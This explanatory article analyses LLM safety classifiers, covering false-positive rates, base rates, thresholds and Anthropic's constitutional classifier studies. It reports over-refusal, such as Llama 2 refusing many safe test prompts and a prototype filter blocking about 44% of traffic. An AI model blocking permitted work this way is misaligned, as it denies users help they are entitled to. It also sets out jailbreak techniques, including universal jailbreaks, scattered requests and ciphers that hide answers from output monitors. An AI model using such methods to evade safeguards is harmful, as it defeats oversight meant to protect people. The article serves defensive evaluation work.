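# Safety classifier model size and the false-positive cost of blocking jailbreaks

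## What does a safety classifier decide, and how are its mistakes counted?

A safety classifier is a model that scores text for harmfulness, so that the system around it can block whatever scores too high. Companies that run chatbots and other services on large language models often place one beside the main model (the guarded model) to stop requests and answers that the main model ought to refuse but might not. Every such classifier misses some harmful conversations and wrongly blocks some harmless ones, such as a chemistry student's homework or a novelist's question about poisons. Running a classifier also takes computation, and a larger one takes more. A provider therefore has reason to ask whether a larger classifier would block fewer harmless conversations while catching as many harmful ones, and the answer depends a good deal on how these mistakes are counted.

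Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to get around that training and draw out the answer. In the post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic tested a version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The model blocked 14% of them with refusal training alone, and over 95% when classifiers were added. The test included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 14% figure doesn't measure how often Claude refused ordinary harmful requests.

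*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the post, focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. Its reasoning is that a novice attempting a long technical process, such as making a chemical weapon, needs detailed and correct answers at nearly every step and cannot check them, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of little use.

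When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned models on successful attacks, the resistance the models gained did not carry over reliably to new settings, for instance from ordinary text to computer code. A separate classifier has the practical advantage that developers can retrain it without changing the model it guards. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are trained on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and restricted content, so handling a new threat requires new rules and another round of training. Safety training and classifiers can also be combined. On a sample of prompts from Anthropic's own attack-testing programme, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and about 14% against one with it. Adding a classifier on the prompts cut that to 2%, and adding another on the answers cut it to 0.5%.

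### Prompt, answer or both

An input classifier scores only the prompt, an output classifier scores only the answer, and an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt that produced it. The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built produces a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word) while the guarded model is still writing, and the system cuts the answer off as soon as a score passes the limit.

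The difference matters because some harmful exchanges look harmless when the prompt and the response are read separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a request through harmless-looking material, or who got the guarded model to answer in a disguised vocabulary that makes sense only beside the prompt. The researchers replaced an input and an output classifier with one exchange classifier and paid people to attack both systems. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, or about half as many per attempt. That ratio is uncertain because the second count is so small, and the systems guarded different Claude models. But unlike in many other comparisons, both systems had been set to refuse 0.1% of the same collection of everyday conversations,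 so neither could look safer merely by blocking more.

### Recall, false positives and the base rate

A safety classifier either flags or passes each item it reads, and each item is in truth either harmful or harmless. This gives four counts: true positives (harmful, flagged), false negatives (harmful, passed), false positives (harmless, flagged) and true negatives (harmless, passed). The main measures are three ratios calculated from these counts.

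- Recall, R, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Many papers call it the true-positive rate.
- The false-positive rate, F, is the share of harmless items that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful.

Recall and the false-positive rate each look at one kind of item only, so neither changes when harmful items become rarer. Precision mixes the two kinds, and it depends on the base rate, π, the share of all traffic that is harmful. Take N conversations. Of these, πN are harmful and the classifier flags πRN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Divide the correct flags by all flags and N cancels:

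precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The same relation is easier to think with as odds, that is, correct flags for each wrong one:

precision odds = πR / ((1 − π)F)

At a fixed recall, halving F doubles the odds that a flag is right. Raising recall from 95% to 100% improves those odds by only about 5%.

An example shows how lopsided this gets. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 10 are harmful in the way the classifier is meant to detect, and suppose recall is 95%. This base rate is assumed. The example uses two false-positive rates in turn. The first is 0.38%, the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on Anthropic's traffic. The second is 0.05%, the share of traffic that a later system by Cunningham and colleagues flagged.

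| False-positive rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Harmful conversations flagged (expected) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 9.5 | about 0.25% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 9.5 | about 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9.5 | about 49% |

For half of all flags to be correct, F would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless conversation in 100,000. Even at the better of the two measured rates, the classifier blocks more than fifty innocent users for each guilty one. Low precision therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is bad. It matters most when the provider decides how to respond to a flag, because a rule that closed accounts after one flag would affect almost only innocent users. For an ordinary user, the figure that matters is F, the chance that a harmless conversation gets blocked.

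Strictly, the 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all traffic flagged, whether harmful or not. A provider can calculate it from its logs, but calculating the false-positive rate requires someone to determine which flagged conversations were harmless. If 10 in a million conversations are harmful, the two rates differ by at most 0.001 percentage points, so the flag rate can be used in place of the false-positive rate. This substitution would be misleading if harmful traffic were common.

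Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the same formula to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He imagined a small installation producing a million log records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson thought that nobody would bother to check them by then. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. The fallacy in his title is to hear that a detector is "99% accurate" and forget how rare the thing it detects is. More than twenty years later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate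 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that his field still had no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

The base rate also depends on what counts as harm. *ToxicChat* (2023) labelled a random sample of real prompts to a public chatbot, using a broad definition of toxicity that covers offensive language, and found that 7.22% were toxic. At that base rate, a classifier with R at 95% and F at 0.38% has a precision of about 95%, compared with a quarter of one per cent at a base rate of 10 in a million. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that try to predict misbehaviour before it happens, states an assumed base rate of 8% and reports precision at that rate. Precision is hard to use without a base rate, because the same classifier would score 99.6% on a test set that is half harmful.

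### The threshold and the ROC curve

Most classifiers produce a score, and the system flags any item that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also blocks more harmless ones. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that work from the guarded model's internal signals, and they set the thresholds in a common way. They scored a set of harmless prompts, fixed a false-positive budget, and chose the threshold so that only that share of the prompts scored above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 1%, ten prompts score above the threshold.

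The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection) plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the corner where the system flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. Random guessing gives the diagonal between them, and a useful classifier's curve lies above it. Axelsson notes that a proper curve has no dips. If it dips between two thresholds, an operator can pick one of the two at random for each item and get a point on the straight line between them, which lies above the dip.

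A single pair of figures, such as 90% recall at 1% false positives, is one point on this curve. A provider can move along the curve just by changing the threshold. Reaching a higher curve requires a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless content, which a larger model or better training data may provide.

The provider can then use an improved classifier to catch more harmful items or to flag fewer harmless ones. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful items follow bell curves of the same width, with centres 3.6 standard deviations apart. A false-positive rate of 1% then goes with a recall of about 90%. If a better classifier moves the centres 4.0 standard deviations apart, the provider can set the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1% and raise recall to about 95%, or to keep recall at about 90% and cut the false-positive rate to about 0.33%. The first choice improves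 the odds that a flag is right by about 6%, and the second triples them.

The same improvement from a larger classifier can be reported as fewer false positives or as more attacks caught, depending on which rate the researchers held fixed. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest recall on their jailbreaks while keeping the false-positive rate under set ceilings. Under that rule, a better classifier has higher recall, but its false-positive rate can stay near the ceiling whatever its size. To find out how classifier size affects false positives at the same level of protection, one has to compare false-positive rates at equal recall.

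That works when one curve lies above the other everywhere. When the curves cross, neither classifier is better at every false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues found such a case when they compared two detectors with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the guarded model. One was a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations. The other was MTK, which tracks a prompt's position among known harmless and malicious examples from layer to layer. At a false-positive budget of 1%, the probe caught an average of 41.6% of jailbreaks across twelve families, and MTK caught 17.4%. At 5%, MTK led by 74.2% to 68.3%. The two detectors' actual false-positive rates on fresh prompts were close to each other at each budget, so uneven thresholds do not explain the reversal, though at the 1% budget those rates are based on two or three flagged prompts out of 500.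 A provider that can accept 5% false positives would pick MTK, but one that needs 0.1% would have to compare the detectors at that rate.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one. By that measure MTK wins the comparison just described, 0.962 to 0.938, even though it loses at a 1% false-positive rate. The AUROC averages over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, so the range below 0.5%, where a public chatbot might have to operate, can contribute at most 0.005 to it. Tehabsim and colleagues found one family of attacks on which MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% at a false-positive rate of 5.4%. With the threshold loosened to a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all of them. Most of the attacks had scored just below the first threshold, so MTK caught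 far fewer there than bell-shaped score distributions would suggest.

### Why one number at one threshold cannot settle the matter of size

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor measure when harms are rare. In the example of a million conversations, a classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% is right 99.95% of the time. A classifier that never flags anything scores higher, at 99.999%. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the general point that when there are many easy negatives, accuracy can stay high even though the system misses much of the real risk.

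F1 is harder to dismiss because it ignores true negatives and many published comparisons rely on it. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Because F1 includes precision, it depends on the proportion of harmful material in the test set, which is usually far higher than in real traffic.

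A hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts shows how F1 can mislead. One classifier has 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, for an F1 of 0.95. Another has 85% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate, for an F1 of 0.92. In a million almost entirely harmless conversations, the first would block about 50,000 harmless ones and the second about 5,000. If the scores follow the bell curves assumed earlier, the second is also the better classifier, and its F1 is lower only because of where its threshold is set. Lowering that threshold until it too flags 5% of harmless prompts would raise its recall to about 97.5% and its F1 to 0.96.

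This problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes, because there is no reason to expect their default thresholds to be comparable. The risk is greatest with guard models, which are safety classifiers released for general use, usually language models fine-tuned to cover many kinds of harm. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard model adapted to a local language setting, explains that these models answer with a verdict in words, which amounts to a threshold fixed in advance. To draw a curve, the study had to estimate a probability behind each verdict and then vary the cut-off.

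Models can need very different thresholds to meet the same false-positive limit. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares small models that decide when an assistant should offer help. To keep false alarms at 2%, the six candidates for deployment needed thresholds that differed by more than a factor of three. In the worst case, a model lost 28 points of F1 when it used another model's threshold. These were not safety classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Detectors of prompt injection (instructions smuggled into the material a model reads) are more similar to safety classifiers. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), several detectors separated attacks from harmless prompts reasonably well overall but did poorly at strict false-positive limits. Detectors that did not always have the highest average F1 were sometimes more reliable at those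 limits. The paper suggests badly calibrated scores as the cause but does not include the test that would show it.

### Which harmless prompts?

The false-positive rate F depends on the classifier, the threshold and the population of harmless prompts in the denominator, and changing that population can change F substantially. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of ordinary instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the guarded model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and guarded model exceeded 5%. Some of the excess is due to chance, because each threshold was set using only 200 prompts, but Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance alone would rarely raise a rate above about 9%.

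Studies in this field often use three collections of prompts. Two were created out of concern about chat models' over-refusal (refusing or blocking a harmless request), but they can also test a classifier.

*XSTest* is the oldest and smallest of these test sets. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote its 250 safe questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types, to resemble unsafe ones on the surface. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or figures of speech, such as killing time. Others ask about violence in video games, the definition of a crime, historical atrocities or the private details of fictional characters. The set also has 200 unsafe questions for contrast, most of them made by slightly editing a safe one, so that killing a Python process (a running computer program) becomes killing a person. The set was hard for models at the time. Meta's Llama 2,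 with its original instructions, refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to oversensitivity to particular words.

Newer chat models answer nearly all of XSTest, and *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) offers a larger and harder replacement. They used a language model with few safety restrictions to write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and to rewrite each as five prompts that sound alarming but are safe. Filtering by a vote of three other language models left about 80,000 prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused, and a separate set of 600 truly toxic prompts helps identify models that answer everything.

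The vote wrongly passed 16% of the prompts that experts had labeled toxic. From this, Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the supposedly safe set is toxic. A flawless classifier would block those prompts and so appear to have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.8%. The toxic share could well be higher in the hard subset, because it consists of prompts that several models refused, and models are likely to refuse toxic prompts that the vote missed.

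For *WildChat* (2024), Zhao, Ren and colleagues gave the public free access to chatbots running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to publish the logs. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations in 68 languages, a little over half of them in English. Nobody designed these prompts to trigger a filter, so the set comes much closer to the traffic a provider sees, but for the same reason not all of them are benign. At least one of two automatic toxicity detectors flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. The logs also include well-known jailbreak prompts copied from the internet. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a later, larger release that dropped 1.54 million toxic conversations and kept 3.20 million. How much the contamination matters depends on the classifier.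 One of the two detectors labeled 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual content, which a classifier for chemical weapons should pass but a general guard model might rightly flag.

A test set's size limits how small a false-positive rate it can measure. One flagged question out of XSTest's 250 is already 0.4%, so XSTest is too small to distinguish a rate of 0.38% from one of 0.05%. That takes thousands of harmless conversations, which WildChat has. XSTest and OR-Bench are better for finding where a classifier goes wrong, because they contain many cases near the border between harmful and harmless that are rare in everyday traffic. Sharma and colleagues used both kinds of set when choosing their thresholds, allowing the classifiers to add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives on WildChat's longer conversations and at most 5 points on OR-Bench.

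## How much over-refusal did constitutional classifiers add?

In the 2025 study by Sharma and colleagues, the final constitutional classifier system raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier prototype refused about 44% of the service's traffic. The final system used a smaller classifier model than the prototype, but the rules, training data and thresholds also changed, so the comparison can't show whether smaller classifiers block fewer harmless conversations.

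### From written rules to two classifiers

Both systems started from written lists of permitted and restricted content, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic's 2025 post gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. In the finished system, the restricted list covered acquiring, making and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and getting around the controls on them. The permitted list was much broader, and included ordinary chemistry, such as school experiments and cleaning products, and everyday topics such as gardening. It also included harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as writing ransomware or running a Ponzi scheme. Those requests were left to the guarded model's own refusal training, so the classifiers had a much narrower job than a general filter for harmful content.

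The researchers turned the rules into training data with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. It wrote prompts for each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model filtered out any refusals. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them, changed the background instructions, and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several changes. They also added a pool of harmless prompts and answers from outside contractors to reduce false positives. That pool included nothing from real users, whose traffic the classifiers would screen.

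The input classifier puts the user's prompt into a template that describes the task and ends just before the verdict. The score comes from the model's probabilities for the next word. The template also includes an instruction to flag any attempt to set up a cipher or private language, whatever its content, because attackers can use such codes to hide an answer from the output classifier. The system may therefore block someone who is only playing with a harmless code. That block would be correct under the instructions, but the user would experience it as over-refusal.

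The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing, so its score after each token is an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will turn out harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained it by minimising

loss = λ · L + Σₖ BCE(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, pₖ is the estimate after k tokens, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. L is the ordinary penalty for predicting text badly, which the researchers kept, with a weight λ, as a form of regularisation. Each estimate mixes the newest raw score, sₖ, with the highest score so far:

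pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. Early in training, every token contributes its own signal, which keeps training stable. Later in training, the estimate can only rise as the answer goes on, which matches real use, where a decision to stop is final.

Streaming makes false positives harder to avoid because a single high score can cut off a harmless answer. The average answer in the study's sample of Claude.ai traffic was about 600 tokens long, so its score had to stay below the threshold about 600 times. Cunningham and colleagues later described a related problem that arises when a harmful answer and a harmless one open with the same words. Standard training to predict the final label from that opening pushes the estimate towards one half for both, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet.

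The researchers also gave up some accuracy to score answers as they streamed. In their tests, the sentence-completion format distinguished harmful from harmless text better than token-by-token scoring did, for both prompts and answers, but token-by-token scoring was simpler to run on a live answer.

### The prototype

For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard that model. The rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited 405 people to attack the system, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of technical details. The researchers estimated from activity logs and self-reported hours that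 the attackers worked for 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The study's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours corresponds to the bottom of that range.

None of the 113 reports that the attackers submitted had answers to all ten questions, and nine had answers to more than six. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the checklist, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by getting very long answers that scored points through their length.

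Thousands of hours of failed attacks on the prototype do not show how well it would have held at a refusal rate that users would accept. The researchers deliberately favoured robustness when they designed the classifiers and set the thresholds, and at a 44% refusal rate even a mediocre classifier catches nearly everything. For example, if the scores of harmless and harmful items follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are only 2 standard deviations apart, a threshold that flags 44% of harmless items catches about 97% of harmful ones. A threshold that flags 0.38% of harmless items catches about 25%. The prototype was probably much better than this hypothetical classifier.

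### The finished system

The researchers then fine-tuned new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This system used the narrower chemical-weapons rules described above. They also applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which gives a middle case between the two systems.

| | Prototype | Improved method, broad rules | Finished system |
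|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model for the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Weapons covered by the rules | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Same as the prototype | Chemical only |
| Machine-generated attack conversations added to the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusals on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% | About 1.74% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
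| Main test of protection | Live attacks by paid participants | Replay of a sample of those attacks | Machine-generated jailbreaks |

The last two refusal figures measure slightly different things. Sharma and colleagues describe 1.74% as a false-positive rate on production traffic, whereas 0.38 is the difference between the refusal rates with and without classifiers.

To test the finished system, the researchers combined known jailbreak methods, new ones from internal testing and various text transformations into attacks on ten chemical-weapons questions. They discarded any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer even from a helpful-only model. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude from 86% to 4.4%, and no single transformation got answers to all ten questions. This test was stricter for the defence than the prototype's, because an attack succeeded if the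 answer covered about a quarter of what an unguarded model typically gives, rather than half.

In other ways the test was easier for the classifiers. Thousands of prompts all asked for the same ten things, and nobody revised them after seeing what was blocked. The main test also scored complete answers, while a streaming system shows the user everything up to the moment it stops. In a separate check on 10,000 attacks, 117 answers (1.17%) already contained harmful information when the output classifier cut them off.

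In February 2025, Anthropic tested the system against human attackers in a week-long public demonstration. Anyone could try to make a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The finished system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's per-token prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges, in which the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long. The input classifier reads the whole prompt, so it accounts for about 97% of the tokens the two classifiers read. Under this method, the added cost is proportional to the classifiers' price per token, so classifiers at twice Haiku's price would add about 47%. The researchers chose Haiku to reduce this cost and did not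 present the smaller size as a way to reduce refusals.

### How the thresholds were set

The finished system has one classifier for prompts and one for answers, each with its own threshold, and blocks a conversation if either score is too high. The two classifiers' false positives therefore add up, except where both flag the same conversation. If each blocked a different 0.3% of harmless conversations, the system would block 0.6%. The classifiers had to share one limit on false positives, so the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and scored each pair as a whole.

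A pair had to stay within the two ceilings already mentioned (0.5 additional percentage points on WildChat's longer conversations and 5 on OR-Bench) and keep the whole system's false-positive rate on WildChat's single prompts to at most 5%. The researchers chose the pair that had the highest recall on their jailbreak dataset among those that met all three limits.

The 4.4% result also comes from that dataset. Sharma and colleagues held out 5,681 attacks built with methods absent from the training data, but they describe these as a subset of the dataset and mention no separate set of attacks for choosing thresholds. The reported protection may therefore be slightly overstated. The effect is probably small, because the researchers were adjusting only two numbers against thousands of examples. The 0.38 figure doesn't have this problem, because they didn't use the Claude.ai conversations behind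 it to choose the thresholds.

The procedure does affect how to read the 0.38-point rise on Claude.ai, though, because it lets false positives increase as far as the limits allow if that catches more attacks. The rise is not far below the 0.5 points allowed on WildChat's longer conversations. With the same classifiers, tighter limits would probably have produced a smaller rise and weaker protection.

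### How firm is the 0.38 figure?

The researchers measured the increase on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. In that sample, 0.38 percentage points is 19 additional refusals. Anthropic reported that the increase was not statistically significant, which is plausible with so few cases, but that does not mean the classifiers had no effect on users.

Anthropic published separate error bars for the refusal rates with and without classifiers, so both include the uncertainty in Claude's own refusals. Suppose Claude alone refused 1% of the sample and Claude with classifiers refused 1.38%. Comparing the two rates as if they came from separate samples gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of roughly −0.04 to 0.8 percentage points, which includes zero.

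Both systems probably handled the same 5,000 conversations, in which case comparing their results conversation by conversation is more informative. The classifiers can block a conversation that Claude would have answered, but they cannot make Claude answer one it would have refused. Every additional block is therefore an effect of the classifiers, apart from any random variation in Claude's own replies. On that reading, the 19 additional blocks imply that the classifiers raised the true refusal rate by about 0.23 to 0.59 percentage points.

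Later accounts also omit some of the figure's qualifications. Anthropic's 2026 post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes it as a 0.38% increase in refusals on harmless queries. The original sample was ordinary traffic, which could have included a few harmful requests, although these are probably too rare to matter much. Cunningham and colleagues call it a refusal rate of 0.38%, omitting that it is an increase over what Claude already refused. They also write that the refusals and extra computation limited the system's viability for deployment, whereas Sharma and colleagues presented the same two figures as evidence that it was viable.

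An average over all traffic also hides differences between users. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in over-refusal was more noticeable on chemistry questions, as expected of classifiers trained to detect content about chemical weapons.

### Why size cannot take the credit for the fall from 44%

The fall from 44% to 0.38 points coincided with the use of a smaller model, but also with narrower rules, a much fuller list of harmless topics, more training data, more ways of varying the examples, better training settings and new thresholds. The researchers also left out the machine-generated attack conversations, because the harmless examples that came with them were too close to the restricted categories and made the training data noisier. Nobody measured how much each change contributed.

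In the middle case in the table, the rules still covered all four kinds of weapon, but refusals fell from about 44% to about 1.74%. Narrower coverage therefore cannot explain most of the fall.

Moving the thresholds could in principle explain the whole drop, and a provider could do that in an afternoon without retraining anything. For example, a classifier much better than the mediocre one imagined above might have harmless and harmful scores that follow bell curves 3.6 standard deviations apart. Raising its threshold until it flags 1.74% of harmless items instead of 44% would lower its recall from nearly 100% to about 93%.

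Some evidence suggests that the classifiers themselves improved too. When the researchers replayed a sample of the paid attackers' prompts, fewer got through the Haiku version than through the prototype, even though the Haiku version had a far lower refusal rate. But the attackers had spent weeks looking for prompts that beat the prototype, and such prompts are likely to work less well on any other classifier. Sharma and colleagues also caution that nobody had attacked the new version directly.

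Later results make it even less plausible that size was the main cause. Cunningham and colleagues compared their exchange classifier with a rebuilt version of the 2025 system, a pair of input and output classifiers with rules covering all four kinds of weapon. The input classifier again came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the output classifier from a smaller internal model. This rebuilt system refused 0.073% of production traffic, less than a twentieth of the 1.74% that the 2025 method had produced with similarly broad rules. One known difference is the threshold, which Cunningham and colleagues set for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a much tighter limit than in 2025. Differences in the training data, the guarded model and the traffic may account for some of the rest. The two studies did not test protection on the same attacks, so the lower refusal rate may have come with some loss of recall.

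Anthropic claims that its next generation of classifiers cut refusals by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The reduction is about 32% when measured against the rebuilt system's 0.073%, so most of the improvement had already happened without the new design. Anthropic had described similar progress when it announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, saying it had cut the classifiers' false positives by a factor of ten since first describing them and by a factor of two since May.

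Changes to the rules can have effects just as large. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, with a biology classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to exempt many harmless uses in detail, produced new training data from it and retrained the classifier. Biology questions then went to the weaker model about 85% less often, and Anthropic mentions no change in the classifier's size. Part of that reduction came from a decision to allow questions that the original rules had blocked as a wide safety margin, although Anthropic already considered them very likely harmless.

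## Does a larger classifier catch more at the same false-positive rate?

In the most controlled test so far, Sharma and colleagues trained safety classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at fixed limits on false positives. Cunningham and colleagues later found the same result when they compared two classifiers, and researchers outside Anthropic have found a similar pattern, with exceptions, in prompt injection detectors. None of these studies compared classifiers of different sizes on live traffic, so we can only infer how many fewer conversations a larger classifier would wrongly block.

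### Five sizes, with the training held fixed

The classifiers in the five-size experiment all started from snapshots in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet series, so they presumably share much of their design and early training. This avoids a common problem in size comparisons, where the larger model is also newer or comes from a different family. Sharma and colleagues used the same training settings and amount of training data for all five sizes, and left out examples longer than 100,000 tokens. They ran the experiment for both input and output classifiers.

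They then compared classifiers at fixed false-positive limits and report that recall rose consistently with classifier size. They deliberately varied only size, unlike in the move from the 2025 prototype to the finished system.

A learning rate that suits a small model may suit a large one less well. Because the settings were held fixed, some of the five models probably performed below their best, and the experiment can't show which. This could make the measured effect of size too large or too small.

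### Attacks the classifier has not seen

Recall on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how well a classifier will protect a model, because attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected timestamped jailbreaks that circulated on public websites in 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

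Sharma and colleagues tested for the same weakness with the 5,681 held-out attacks, which use methods absent from the training data. The larger input classifiers had smaller generalisation gaps, meaning they lost less recall when moving from familiar attacks to unfamiliar ones.

A classifier that generalises less well to unfamiliar attacks can end up flagging more harmless prompts. Suppose two input classifiers perform equally well on familiar attacks and each flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, but on unfamiliar attacks one catches 90% and the other 80%. A provider that wants the weaker one to catch 90% has to lower that classifier's threshold. If the scores follow the bell curves used earlier, this raises its false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 1.6%.

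The output classifiers unexpectedly caught more of the held-out attacks than of the familiar ones. One of the two explanations Sharma and colleagues offer is that the novelty lies in the prompts, while an output classifier sees only the answers. An answer to an unfamiliar prompt can look much like the answers in the training data, so the held-out set doesn't really test whether an output classifier generalises.

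The other explanation is that the held-out attacks more often impaired the guarded model's ability to answer sensibly, and garbled answers may look more suspicious. Sharma and colleagues present this as a hypothesis based on preliminary experiments. Later measurements by Cunningham and colleagues make it plausible. Claude Opus 4 answered a set of hard science questions with 74.2% accuracy, which fell to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that disguised the request and the answer.

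So the finding that larger classifiers handle new attacks better applies only to input classifiers. For output classifiers, the experiment supports the simpler claim that recall rises with size.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 against a model a third its size

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published a comparison of only two classifier sizes, but they tested them on attacks from people. Both models were exchange classifiers, trained with the same pipeline to detect content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The larger started from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller from an internal Anthropic model about a third the size. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat.

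They then ran both classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which paid attackers had tried to extract harmful information. None of the attackers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. An attack counted as successful if the complete answer was harmful according to the grading checklist and the classifier had not flagged it at any point. Fewer attacks succeeded against the larger classifier.

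The paper shows the size of the difference only in a chart, but another of its results narrows it down. A linear probe on the guarded model's activations let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. The probe beat the smaller classifier and almost matched the larger one, so the attack success rate was above 1.4% with the smaller classifier and a little under 1.4% with the larger one. These are not strictly miss rates, because they are shares of all the exchanges, some of which may have contained nothing harmful to catch. But both classifiers faced the same exchanges, so the ratio between their attack success rates equals the ratio between their miss rates.

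The smaller classifier's scores also seem to have added little information to the larger one's. A weighted average of the two was only modestly better than either alone, even though the researchers chose the weights using the test data.

This comparison isolates the effect of size less cleanly than the five-size experiment does, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and the internal model may differ in more than parameter count. The paper doesn't describe the internal model further. Part of the advantage could come from a better base model, which a provider might get without paying for a bigger one. The researchers also cut the exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't cover attacks hidden in longer conversations.

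### From more attacks caught to fewer people blocked

Both experiments held the false-positive rate fixed and compared recall. The user asks how false positives differ when recall is fixed, and part of the answer follows from logic. Suppose that at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the smaller classifier catches 90% of attacks and the larger one catches 95%. If we raise the larger classifier's threshold until it also catches only 90%, its false-positive rate will be 0.1% or lower, because a higher threshold can remove flags but cannot add any.

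For that one level of recall, the argument holds whatever the shape of the two ROC curves. To claim that the larger classifier blocks fewer harmless conversations at *every* level of recall, we must also assume that the curves don't cross. How much the false-positive rate falls depends on how many harmless prompts score between the larger classifier's old and new thresholds, and it doesn't fall at all if there are none.

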